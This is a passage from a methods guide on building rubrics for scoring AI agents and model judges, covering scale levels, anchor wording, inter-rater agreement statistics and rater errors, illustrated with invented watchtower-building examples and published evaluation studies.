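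Scoring each criterion in its own call usually worked better than scoring them together, which Huynh and colleagues attribute to an early impression influencing later answers. People may be prone to the same effect, so having them score every tower on one criterion before they start on the next is an easy precaution. If the evaluation needs an overall verdict, asking for one as a separate criterion is safer than assuming that an average of the parts will match it.

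### Whether the levels are really in order

The levels of a criterion form an ordinal scale only if each step up is an improvement in the same respect for every performance. A scale from "gaps in the walls" to "walls complete" meets this condition. "Wooden, natural, overacted" does not, because the best performance is in the middle and the two ends are different faults.

Granqvist and colleagues used a dimension called scope adherence, which rated outputs as below target, on target or above target. Five experts labelled 30 outputs and agreed less on this dimension than on any other. One expert marked only one output as below target, while another marked 13. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, but they note that it isn't strictly appropriate because below and above target are opposite failures, so the three levels don't run from worst to best.

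An invented example shows how misleading the coefficient can be. Two raters judge whether the sentry stayed within its role in 20 scenes. Both rate the same ten scenes as on target. Of the other ten, both rate three as below target and three as above it. They disagree on each of the last four, with each rater calling two below target and two above.

| How the researcher treats the labels | Kappa |
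|---|---|
| Ordered from below to above, quadratic weights | 0.20 |
| Three unordered categories | 0.68 |
| On target or not | 1.00 |

Quadratic weights penalize a split between "below" and "above" four times as heavily as one between "below" and "on". Yet only the second split is a disagreement about whether the sentry failed, because "below" and "above" both count as failures.

The simplest fix is to treat the labels as unordered and use unweighted kappa or nominal alpha, which keeps the information about which way the agent went wrong. If the evaluation needs a score, both failures can count as 0 and "on target" as 1, as Granqvist and colleagues did in their later analysis. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for scoring with rubrics and model judges, similarly scores the length of a chatbot's reply as 0 if it is "too brief" or "too verbose" and 1 if it is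 "just right", and measures agreement with unweighted kappa.

When failures vary in degree, it is better to use two ordered criteria, one for how much of its task the agent left undone and one for how far it went beyond the task. A single three-way label can't record both failures when, for example, a sentry forgets to search a cart and then burns it down.

### How many levels people can use

The best-known experiment on the number of levels is in Preston and Colman's *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000). They asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates, to rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 categories and one with 101, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings.

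| Categories | Test-retest reliability | Discriminating power (t) | Easy to use (0–100) | Lets me express my feelings (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 19.2 | 78.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 | 81.4 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 18.6 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 21.5 | 81.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 22.2 | 81.5 | 68.8 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 23.7 | 81.0 | 72.9 |
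| 10 | 0.93 | 22.3 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 23.0 | 76.7 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

Preston and Colman found that scales with two to four categories did worst on both test-retest reliability and discriminating power. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between a person's first and second ratings. Discriminating power is a t statistic for how clearly the ratings separated the people who gave the highest overall marks from those who gave the lowest. Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 categories and consider the popularity of five-point scales less justified.

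Their data support five levels better than that conclusion suggests. The five-point scale's test-retest reliability did not differ significantly from that of any other scale, and people found it the easiest to use. The experiment also tested whether people rated their own experience consistently, rather than whether different people agreed about the same thing, as rubric scoring requires. And only the ends of its scales had labels, whereas every level of a rubric has a description. It is much harder to describe ten levels of watchtower quality that raters can tell apart than to circle 8 out of 10 for prompt service.

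Evidence on agreement between raters is older and less consistent. According to Preston and Colman, A. W. Bendig found in the 1950s that agreement was about the same with three, five, seven or nine categories and fell with eleven. In a 1985 simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, agreement rose up to seven categories and then levelled off, even with 100.

Later work supports a similar range. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, set the minimum at four categories and found little gain beyond seven. They also warn that offering more options than people can tell apart is likely to add error. Five levels are therefore a reasonable default. A sixth or seventh is worth adding only if the designer can describe a difference that raters will notice.

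### The same work on three numerical ranges

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three scoring ranges in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They drew 25 items from each of six benchmarks, 150 in all. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored every item from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The students used the ranges in random order, in sessions about a week or more apart, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores.

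The table gives absolute-agreement ICCs. The human figures describe the average of all twelve students, and the human-model figures compare that average with the average of the six models.

| Items judged | Human, 0–5 | Human, 0–10 | Human, 0–100 | Human-model, 0–5 | Human-model, 0–10 | Human-model, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.976 | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
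| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.881 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| All 150 items | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

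The human figures look almost perfect because they are for a panel of twelve. A single student's scores would have an ICC of about 0.65 on the 0–5 range, 0.57 on 0–10 and 0.63 on 0–100, according to the conversion formula given earlier. On the 0–5 range, the single-student ICC would be about 0.79 for sentence similarity but only 0.43 for open-ended answers and 0.38 for truthfulness. The reliability of an evaluation with one rater per item is likely to be closer to these single-student figures.

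The range of the scale affected agreement less than what people were judging did. The students' lower agreement on 0–10 also came almost entirely from the six men, whose ICC fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10. The ICC for the six women was almost unchanged, at 0.933 and 0.932. In a group of six, one or two people with unusual rating habits could produce such a drop.

The 0–5 scale gave the highest agreement between people and models overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–100 was best for sentence similarity and 0–10 for open-ended answers. The choice of model affected agreement more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the human average was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for the much smaller Mistral 7B. All six models tested are now well behind the best available, so the scales may rank differently for current judges.

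The overall figure of 0.853 also doesn't show how poorly the models did on open-ended work. On the 0–5 range, the average model score for an MT-Bench answer differed from the average human score by 8.5% of the scale, compared with 10.2% for sentence similarity. Yet the ICC was 0.517 for the answers and 0.905 for the sentences, probably because the answers, like the middling watchtowers, varied little in quality.

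Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores on all three ranges, so their results don't directly test a five-level rubric. A student could give a 3.7, for example, and with one decimal place a 0–5 range has 51 possible scores. The study shows the effect of changing the scale's endpoints, but it can't show whether people agree better with five discrete levels than with ten.

### Checklists and graded levels

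Reducing the scale to two levels almost always makes agreement look better. If a tower passes with a 4 or a 5, A and B agree on 17 of the 20 varied towers, or 85%, compared with 55% on five levels. Plain kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.68. But quadratic weighted kappa was already 0.85 on the full scale, because the two raters were never more than one level apart. The pass mark hides their small disagreements, but also the difference between a ruin and a usable tower with holes in its walls.

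*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similar gap in real annotations of whether a language model had corrected its answer. Kappa was between 0.42 and 0.54 on five levels, depending on the annotators and on which passage of the paper gives the figure, and between 0.68 and 0.76 on two. The researchers concluded that readers could not reliably tell a partial correction from an unchanged or worse answer, so they based their results on the two-level distinction.

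Raw percentages exaggerate how much agreement improves with fewer levels. For *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), people rated political texts on five-point scales, with five ratings for most texts and ten for some. On average, about 50% of a text's raters chose its most common score, and this rose to 72% when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories. Five people choosing at random would average 46% on this measure with five options and 69% with two, so most of the rise comes from simply having fewer options.

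A real checklist replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones, which merging levels does not do. *VideoWeaver* (2026), an evaluation of agents that make long videos, uses yes-or-no metrics for diagnosis because raters may draw the line between "slightly coherent" and "moderately coherent" in different places. Its three annotators were still unanimous on only 67% of the labels, where coin-tossing would give 25%. The raters in *MKA*, by contrast, were almost always unanimous about their itemised requirements. Raters can easily agree on a yes-or-no answer when the question is about a fact, but coherence is a matter of degree, so they can still set the threshold for "yes" differently.

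*Autorubric* allows a closer comparison because it mixes the formats in one rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 chatbot conversations with six criteria. A language model wrote the conversations and their reference labels, and 50 of them were annotated a second time without access to those labels. Gemini 3 Flash then judged all 100.

| Criterion | Format | Kappa, second annotation | Kappa, model judge | Exact matches, model judge | Within one level, model judge |
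|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 0.62 | 0.64 | 87% | – |
| Response length | Three unordered labels | 0.51 | 0.55 | 81% | – |
| Naturalness | Four levels | 0.87 | 0.72 | 58% | 93% |
| Satisfaction | Four levels | 0.78 | 0.65 | 42% | 85% |
| Helpfulness | Four levels | 0.78 | 0.63 | 38% | 85% |
| Specificity | Four levels, plus "not applicable" | 0.57 | 0.55 | 40% | 86% |

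The yes-or-no criterion is the most reliable by exact matches, and naturalness is the most reliable by kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the formats by these figures. Kappa is quadratically weighted for the graded criteria but not for the other two. There is also only one yes-or-no criterion, so its result may reflect factual accuracy more than the format. A model wrote the original labels, so the second-annotation figures do not measure agreement between two people.

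The judge rated 31 of the 34 "moderately helpful" replies as "very helpful", and it used "somewhat satisfied" 8 times, compared with 28 in the reference labels. In effect, the judge was using closer to three levels than four. A small trial can reveal the same problem in human raters. If they keep confusing two neighbouring levels, the designer should either describe the difference more clearly or merge the levels.

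Separate yes-or-no items can also be levels of one ordered scale. In a set of chemistry answers that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test the framework, one item gave about two points for fully explaining a relationship and another gave about one point for partly explaining it. On the "partly" item, the model judge matched the human grader on only 16% of 32 answers (kappa −0.385) and tended to give credit where the grader had not. The item is ambiguous because a student who explains the relationship fully has, in a sense, also explained it partly. A single criterion with the levels "none", "partial" and "full" would remove the ambiguity.

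In simulation exercises for trainee doctors, examiners agree about equally well with checklists and with overall rating scales. But each task needs its own checklist, and a checklist can miss overall quality, as when a tower has every listed feature but is still ugly.

### Odd or even

Raters who can't decide may choose the middle level when the number of levels is odd, whereas an even number forces them to one side. Preston and Colman's table shows no sign that this matters much, since reliability rises steadily from four categories to eight without favouring odd or even. Raters agreed closely on the six-point scale in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*, so an even number of levels can work.

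Removing the middle level of a scale doesn't stop a rater from overusing one score either. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which model judges' scores clustered on a single value, such as 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. On their own four-level criteria, the judge's scores clustered at the top level instead.

An odd number of levels makes sense when the middle level describes something real. In the construction rubric, a 3 means a usable tower with faulty walls. Without that level, raters would have to call such a tower either good or bad, and two people who saw the same faults could judge it differently. An even number makes more sense when the scores lead to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release an agent, and the designer wants every rater to choose a side.

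### When a rater cannot judge

Some raters choose the middle level because they lack the evidence to choose any level. If the video stops before the sentry refuses the bribe, a rater who gives a 3 for naturalness is guessing, but the score looks the same as a considered 3. The form should have a separate "cannot judge" option, and a "not applicable" option for criteria that don't fit the task. For example, Granqvist and colleagues gave ChatInvent requests that it ought to refuse. Correct refusals scored as incomplete because they contained none of the information that the completeness criterion requires.

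A rubric also needs a rule for criteria that the judge could not assess. *Autorubric* lets the user drop such a criterion from the total, count it as zero or give it partial credit. Dropping it is fair if the recording failed by accident, but it rewards an agent that crashed halfway through the scene. An agent with a 4 for construction and a 4 for fidelity averages 4.0 if acting is dropped, but would average 3.0 if its acting had earned a 1.

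Raters can also disagree about when to abstain. In the reference labels, specificity is "not applicable" for 9 of the 100 chatbot conversations. The model judge abstained on 16, including only 6 of those 9. The judge's kappa of 0.55 on specificity excludes all 19 conversations with an abstention from either source, so it doesn't measure this disagreement. An evaluation should report how often each rater abstained and why, because a rater who skips all the hard cases will seem more reliable than one who attempts them.

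## Writing the anchor for each level

After choosing a criterion and the number of levels, a designer needs to describe each level so that two raters would apply the description in the same way without conferring. Smith and Kendall developed a procedure for writing such descriptions for their behaviourally anchored scales, and most of it also applies to scoring agents.

### The Smith and Kendall procedure

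Smith and Kendall called their paper "Retranslation of expectations", after the step in which a second group of people checks the work of the first. For watchtowers, the procedure would run like this:

1. Experienced players watch agents build and write down incidents, meaning specific things that went well or badly. "One wall stops well short of the platform" is an incident, while "shoddy work" is not.
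2. The designer sorts the incidents into groups and writes a definition of the quality that each group has in common. These qualities become the criteria.
3. A second group of players receives the incidents in random order, along with the definitions, and assigns each incident to a quality. The designer drops any incident that too few of them put back where it came from. The usual cut-off is between 50% and 75%.
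4. Players rate how good or bad each remaining incident is, and the designer drops those with widely scattered ratings.
5. The surviving incidents become the anchors for the levels closest to their average ratings.

The table shows invented results for five incidents. Ten players re-sorted the incidents and then rated the remaining ones from 1 to 5. The designer required 70% agreement on the quality and a standard deviation of no more than 1.0 in the ratings.

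| Incident | Soundness | Access | Looks | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wall stops well short of the platform | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Keep |
| A player falls through a hole in the platform | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | Keep |
| The walls are only one block thick | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Drop after rating |
| There is no ladder or staircase | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Keep, under access |
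| Dirt scaffolding is still attached to the outside | 3 | 1 | 6 | – | – | Drop after re-sorting |

Everyone agrees that wall thickness belongs under "soundness", but half the players find thin walls acceptable and rate them 5, while the other half rate them 2, so the incident can't mark any level. The scaffolding incident fails earlier because people can't agree on what kind of fault it is. With a 60% cut-off, it would have stayed under "looks".

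The cut-off for the standard deviation of the ratings needs to fit the scale. Designers sometimes use 1.5 on scales with five to nine points, but this excludes very little on a five-point scale. If two of the ten players chose each of the five levels, the standard deviation would be only 1.4, and the incident would pass even though the players had no shared view of it.

The procedure is laborious, and its advantage over simpler formats was modest. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed the research in 1975 and concluded that the format may be useful mainly for the qualities it identifies, rather than for having behavioural anchors instead of numerical ones. Ratings on these scales could still be unreliable or too generous, and raters did not always judge each quality separately.

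If that view is right, steps 1 to 3 provide most of the benefit, and a team with little time should spend it on defining the criteria. The *LH-Bench* comparison is compatible with this view, since its two rubrics differed in their criteria as well as their anchors. But even with good definitions, bad anchors can still do harm, as the attempts below show.

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, started in a similar way when they built a rubric for the work of coding agents. They examined people's written reasons for preferring one piece of software over another. Of these explanations, 58.5% mentioned whether the software had the requested functions, and 33.8% mentioned whether it ran at all. Experts then settled on eleven criteria and weighted them by how much they judged each one mattered to users, rather than by how often it was mentioned.

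### Adjectives, features, examples and reference standards

An anchor can describe a level in several ways. Here are four versions of level 4 for the soundness of a tower:

| Kind of anchor | Level 4 for structural soundness |
|---|---|
| Evaluative adjective | Good, solid construction |
| Observable feature | One to three blocks missing, but no opening that a player could pass through |
| Example performance | About as sound as the tower in this recording |
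| Reference standard | As sound as a tower that a competent player would build in an hour |

Adjectives are the quickest anchors to write. They fit any task, and "good" clearly ranks above "adequate". But each rater has to decide how well an agent must perform to earn "good" rather than "adequate".

In *SpeechAgents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used anchors of this kind for agents that act out scenes by speaking to each other. GPT-4 read transcripts of the dialogue and scored from 1 to 5 how consistent they were with the scene and characters. The first four levels are headed "Not consistent", "Somewhat consistent", "Moderately consistent" and "Consistent". The sentence or two under each heading mostly adds more words of degree, such as "notable inconsistencies" at level 2 and "minor discrepancies" at level 3.

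One scene printed in the paper shows how easily raters could still disagree. At a community barbecue, a character described as a grill master runs the barbecue station. Halfway through, the event planner thanks him and announces that she has booked a caterer. Without misreading the anchors, one rater could call this a notable inconsistency, because the scene already has a cook, and give a 2, while another could call it a minor discrepancy in an otherwise suitable conversation and give a 3.

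In the main results, every system's average consistency score was either 1.0 or between 3.9 and 4.7. The systems that worked may have been close in quality, but the anchors also gave the judge little reason to use the middle of the scale.

Anchors that describe observable features address this problem because two raters who disagree can check the trace. But these anchors need rewriting for each kind of task, and raters may have to ignore a serious fault that the designer didn't foresee. Features also suit some criteria better than others. Anyone can count missing blocks, but a list of features for a convincing refusal, such as a pause or a firm tone, could also describe an unconvincing one.

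An example performance can convey qualities like that where words don't. A clip of a sentry refusing a bribe at level 3 shows the timing, the voice and the wording together. Shared clips also avoid the flaw in Scott's man-to-man scale, where each officer picked his own examples. But any clip has many features unrelated to its level. If the level 3 sentry speaks quietly, raters may start giving quiet sentries a 3. Using two or three clips per level that differ in everything except quality would reduce this risk.

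In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a set of model judges, each scoring one aspect of an agent's work. They added one or two human-labelled examples, a description of the agent system and an output template to the judges' prompts. The judge of plan quality then caught 52.4% of known planning errors, up from 33.3%. This is weak evidence for the examples in particular, because the test set had only 14 such errors and the other material was added at the same time.

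A reference standard compares the work with what a certain kind of person would produce. This makes a score easy to interpret, because a manager learns more from "as good as a competent employee's work" than from a 4. The same wording can also cover towers, scenes and reports. The judges of a Minecraft settlement-building competition, for instance, use a scale that refers to human builders. But raters may have different people in mind. Someone who plays with architects expects more from a "competent player" than someone who plays with children, and both may expect more as tools improve. The designer can keep the standard constant by having a few competent players build the tower within the hour and showing the results to the raters. The standard then becomes a set of examples, with the same risk of superficial matching.

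Most rubrics would benefit from anchors that combine an observable feature to mark the boundary between two levels, an example to show what that feature looks like, and an adjective as a heading that raters remember.

### Five anchors for a sound tower

Suppose soundness is a separate criterion. The first column below is a quick draft of the anchors, and the second is a more careful one.

| Level | First draft | Rewritten |
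|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor: unsound | A wall does not reach the platform, or there is no platform |
| 2 | Weak: several serious flaws | Every wall reaches the platform, but there is an opening that a player could walk or fall through |
| 3 | Adequate: fairly solid, with some flaws | No such opening, but four or more blocks are missing |
| 4 | Good: solid, with minor flaws | No such opening, and one to three blocks are missing |
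| 5 | Excellent: very solid and fully functional | No blocks are missing |

The rewritten version also needs notes for raters. These should define a missing block as an unintended hole in a wall, a floor or the platform, so that doors, windows and stairwells don't count. They should also tell raters to inspect the tower from every side, flying up if necessary, and to ignore the way up, the view and the tower's looks, which other criteria cover.

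A tower might have complete walls and a complete platform but no ladder or stairs. Three raters using the first draft could give this tower different scores, and each could defend their score from the text. One thinks about the walls and gives it a 5. Another points out that a tower nobody can climb isn't "fully functional" and gives it a 4. The third considers the missing stairs a serious flaw and gives it a 2.

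Every rater gives the tower a 5 with the rewritten anchors. If soundness were the only criterion, a useless watchtower would get full marks, so the rewritten anchors work only if the rubric also scores access. The same tower gets a 2 on the broader anchors for construction quality given earlier. The scores don't conflict, because the 5 is for the structure and the 2 is for the tower as a whole.

The rewritten anchors also have borderline cases. A single block missing from the platform puts a tower at level 2, because a player can fall through the hole. Three blocks missing from different parts of the walls leave it at level 4. A rater who considers repair effort would reverse that order. The designer has to decide whether danger or repair effort matters more, and it is better to discover this conflict by scoring a few test towers than to find it in the final scores. Raters may also disagree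 about whether a narrow gap is a hole or an arrow slit, so a picture of each would help.

A program could apply much of the second version, though a rater would still have to decide which gaps the agent intended. Making anchors more observable often has this effect. The more precisely an anchor describes a level, the less a rater has to judge, and the more the score depends on whether the designer described the right thing.

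### Labelling every level or only the ends

Some scales describe only the top and bottom levels. This saves work, and it can seem more accurate when the quality being rated varies smoothly. But raters then have to define the middle levels themselves, and most performances fall there.

Jia and colleagues took a similar approach with their judges, which score from 0 to 3. They defined 0 and 3 strictly and wrote one shared description for the "middle scores", to keep the scale flexible. In tests, the plan-quality judge scored within one level of a person on 97% of the traces. The researchers found that much of the difference between near and exact matches came from the middle scores, so they treated 1 and 2 as the same level in their analysis. Even then, the judge matched the person on only 69.5% of the traces.

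They later had a program rewrite the prompt for this judge. A language model proposed changes, and the program favoured versions that led the judge to give similar scores each time it scored the same trace. The final prompt describes every part of the scale. For example, a plan whose only fault is that one step could be clearer should score between 2.7 and 2.9. Krippendorff's alpha across five runs of the judge on 59 traces rose from 0.628 to 0.814.

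This is evidence that Jia and colleagues made the judge more consistent with itself, but it doesn't isolate the effect of labelling every level. The new prompt also tells the judge to choose the lower range when uncertain and to give a 0 when the agent wrote no plan, and it encourages decimal scores. If a judge varies between good and excellent, its whole-number scores differ by a full level, but its decimal scores might be 2.8 and 3.0, which barely affects alpha when the distance between scores is their squared difference.

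Some of the new levels also aren't in a sensible order. A plan that fails to address the user's request should score between 0.7 and 0.9, while one with mostly infeasible steps should score between 0.1 and 0.3. It isn't obvious why the first plan is better, even if a judge can apply this order very consistently.

Labelling every level is still the better default for a five-level rubric. It shows the designer where the differences between levels are unclear, and it gives raters who disagree something specific to discuss.

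### Unclear boundaries between levels

People can find a rubric clear when they read it and still apply it differently. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns records of agents' mistakes into tests for other models. Each test stops just before the original agent went wrong, and a different model produces the next step. A language model writes a 0-to-5 rubric for each kind of mistake, and three model judges apply it.

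Two annotators from a pool of eight independently assessed each of 100 such tests. The annotators rated the rubrics' quality 4.75 out of 5 on average. A 5 meant that the boundaries between scores were clear, so at least about three-quarters of the ratings must have been 5s. Yet the most common complaint was unclear boundaries between adjacent scores, which annotators mentioned 21 times. They mentioned ambiguous wording and a mismatch with the behaviour being tested 5 times each, and levels that no response could reach 4 times.

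The annotators' scores suggest the complaint was justified. On the 84 tests that both considered valid and scored, they gave the same score 46.4% of the time and were within one point 72.6% of the time. They agreed 81.0% of the time on whether the model had passed, which required at least a 4. But most responses failed, so much of that agreement could be expected by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.31. Asking people to approve a rubric is therefore a poor substitute for having them score responses with it.

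The boundary between two levels can become unclear when more than one requirement changes, as in a rubric that scores whether a model follows the instructions in an error message. At level 3, the model takes the right approach but leaves the fix incomplete. At level 4, the fix meets every condition in the message and is minimal, with no unrelated trial and error. A fix that is complete but includes something unnecessary matches neither description. Level 5 doesn't resolve this, because it also describes a precise and minimal fix and differs from level 4 mainly in emphasis.

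In one real case, a Python library failed to install, and the error message recommended creating a separate environment for it. Kimi-K3 did so, but also installed a second library that the script didn't need. One judge noticed the extra library and gave a 4, even though level 4 requires a minimal change. Another gave a 4 because the way the model activated the environment could be fragile. The third gave a 5 because the model had followed the main recommendation.

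A judge's choice between 4 and 5 can decide the result, even though both are passes and the boundary between them is vague. Min and colleagues average the three judges' scores and require a mean of at least 4, so scores of 5, 4 and 3 pass, while 4, 4 and 3 fail.

A designer can avoid the problem by changing only one feature per step, as the rewritten soundness anchors try to do. If level 3 described thin walls with gaps and level 4 described thick walls without gaps, raters would score a thin wall without gaps differently depending on which feature they cared about. As with a double-barrelled criterion, the designer could score thickness separately or give gaps priority. Adding "generally" or "for the most part" to both levels would only hide the conflict.

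### Rules for mixed evidence

Some performances will partly fit two levels even when the anchors are carefully written, so the rubric needs a rule for choosing between them. Under a best-fit rule, raters pick the level that matches most of the performance. This suits broad qualities such as naturalness, where one stiff line shouldn't ruin the score of a good scene. Under a worst-fault rule, the most serious flaw sets the level. This suits soundness, because solid floors elsewhere don't make up for one that a player falls through. The anchors alone don't show which rule applies, and raters who follow different rules will disagree even if they see the same faults.

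A tie-breaking rule also helps. "If unsure, choose the lower level" makes raters agree more often but lowers scores overall. This has little effect on how agents rank if doubtful cases are equally common for all of them. It matters more when there is a pass mark, because if the mark is 4, a doubtful 4 is scored as a 3 and fails.

Jia and colleagues' rewritten prompt for judging tool calls shows that exact numbers don't remove the need for such rules. A score of 3 allows at most one minor issue, which the agent must have corrected immediately. A score of 2 applies if, among other alternatives, there are two or three minor issues, or the agent acknowledged between 75% and 99% of errors and recovered. An agent whose only fault is one uncorrected minor issue therefore fits no level, while an agent that had two minor issues and acknowledged 60% of its errors fits both 2 and 1. The prompt's instruction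 to choose the lower score in borderline cases settles both. Alpha across repeated runs still rose from 0.539 to 0.743 with this prompt, so a gain in consistency doesn't prove that the levels cover every case.

Evidence from different sources can also conflict. A log may record that the agent placed twelve ladder blocks, while a player who tries the ladder hits a block at the top. For software, Shi and colleagues distinguish between finding the code for a button and pressing the button to see whether it works. The same distinction applies to the tower, so if the criterion is about use, what happens when someone uses the tower should outweigh the log.

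### Revising anchors until raters agree

Designers usually test anchors on a sample, discuss the disagreements and revise. Shi and colleagues did this for their eleven criteria, each scored from 0 to 2. Two annotators with software experience scored the same work independently. The researchers compared their scores and reasons, revised the anchors and repeated the process until they considered agreement high. A third annotator then studied the work and the first two annotators' scores and reasons, and assigned a final reference score.

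The reported agreement is lower than this description suggests. On 56 pieces of work, the weighted average of Cohen's kappa between the first two annotators was 0.341. Kappa was highest, at 0.622, for whether the code ran, which is fairly easy to observe, and was 0.000 for readability. One annotator may have given every piece the same readability grade, which makes kappa zero however often the two agree. Either way, the scores are no evidence that the revised anchors helped the annotators tell readable code from unreadable code.

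When scoring extra features beyond the request, the first two annotators averaged 0.70 points below the reference on a scale that spans only two points, and they agreed better with each other (kappa 0.289) than with the reference (0.123). The third annotator had read their reasons and still applied a different standard. Two people can settle on a shared interpretation that a newcomer would not get from the text. When the same people revise the anchors and score the work again, some of any improvement probably comes from their practice together, which resembles rater training, rather than from better wording.

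Anchors that suit people may not suit a model judge. Shi and colleagues first gave their judge the human raters' version, but its scores didn't match the reference well enough. Over several rounds, they added detail about what evidence to inspect and how to tell a serious fault from a small one. The judge's average kappa with the reference was still only 0.173.

Whether revising the anchors improves measurement depends on what the raters disagreed about. If one rater counted the missing stairs under soundness and another didn't, a note assigning stairs to access removes the misunderstanding and loses nothing, as long as access has its own score. But a revision can also raise agreement by removing whatever people find hard to judge. In the invented results at the start of this section, the rewritten anchors dropped wall thickness because players disagreed about how much it mattered, not because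 it didn't matter. The anchors also ignore materials, so a stone tower with a flawless wooden platform gets a unanimous 5 even though the sentry's signal fire could burn the platform.

An automatic search for consistency carries the same risk. Jia and colleagues rewarded prompts for low variation between runs and penalised them for departing from the old prompt's average scores. The penalty kept the judge from giving everything the same score, which would have made an alpha of 0.814 impossible. But it compared the new scores with the old prompt's rather than with human ones, and it applied only when the averages differed by more than 0.2. On the 0-to-1 scale that the researchers used to test reliability, that is more than half a level of the original rubric. We therefore can't tell from the rise in alpha whether the rewritten prompt measures plan quality better, worse or about as well as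 before.

Shi and colleagues also tested their rubric by turning its criticisms into instructions and having coding agents revise their work. Scores rose by about 10 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, run in Claude Code, scored 76.9% at first, 96.1% after revising with the feedback, and 82.6% after a second attempt without it. The same rubric scored the revised work, so part of this gain may only mean that the agents did what the rubric rewards. The individual repairs are more persuasive evidence. For example, one agent replaced a placeholder page with forms and navigation, which the researchers confirmed worked in a browser.

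The designer should eventually stop revising the watchtower anchors and have new raters score new towers using only the written text. If the new raters also agree, their agreement comes from the text rather than from the original raters' habits. Some of the new towers should have deliberate faults, including faults the designer dropped from the anchors because people disagreed about them. If a tower with paper-thin walls or a flammable platform still gets a 5, the designer can either restore the missing feature and accept some disagreement, or give the criterion a narrower name, such as "completeness of the walls and floors".

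## How raters differ, and what training changes

Two raters can apply the same anchors to the same tower and still give it different scores. Some of the difference is chance, and some comes from the raters' habits, which leave patterns in the scores that researchers can look for.

### Rater errors and the patterns they leave

Suppose an experienced panel has agreed on scores for the soundness of six watchtowers. Four new raters score the same towers in the same order, and each has one bad habit.

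| | Tower 1 | Tower 2 | Tower 3 | Tower 4 | Tower 5 | Tower 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Severity | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Central tendency | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Contrast | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Drift | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |

The severe rater scores every tower one level below the panel except the fourth, which the panel already gave the lowest score. As with the German students' essays, this severity matters most when different raters score different agents' work, or when there is a pass mark. The remedy is to have all raters score everything or, if that costs too much, at least one common batch to show who is harsh.

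Central tendency is a rater's reluctance to use the ends of the scale. The rater's average matches the panel's, but the scores run only from 2 to 4. A batch of similar towers would produce the same pattern, so the researcher should include a few that clearly deserve a 1 or a 5.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for a similar compression in language models that marked school essays. On Brazilian practice essays with a maximum of 1,000 points, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this difference is a statistical artefact, because the weakest fifth by human score includes essays that a person happened to mark too low. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the test on four English writing tasks, sorting essays by one person's score and comparing the models' scores with a second person's.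 The compression held on two tasks, disappeared on one and reversed on another.

A contrast effect occurs when a rater judges each performance against the one before. Towers 3 and 5 are equally sound, but the rater gave a 2 to the one that came after the best tower and a 4 to the one that came after the worst. Shuffling the order separately for each rater keeps any agent from always following a strong one.

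Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time, here a drop of one level after the fourth tower. If everyone scores in the same order, drift looks like a decline in the quality of the later towers. Shuffling the order helps with this too. Slipping a few early towers back in at the end of the session measures the drift directly.

Halo occurs when a rater's first impression affects their scores on every criterion, so it shows up only when there are several criteria. For example, the panel might give a handsome tower with holes in its walls and no ladder a 2 for soundness, a 1 for access and a 5 for looks, while a rater showing halo gives it 4, 3 and 5. Across many towers, that rater's scores on different criteria correlate more strongly than other raters' do. Some of this correlation is real, since a careful builder tends to do several things well.

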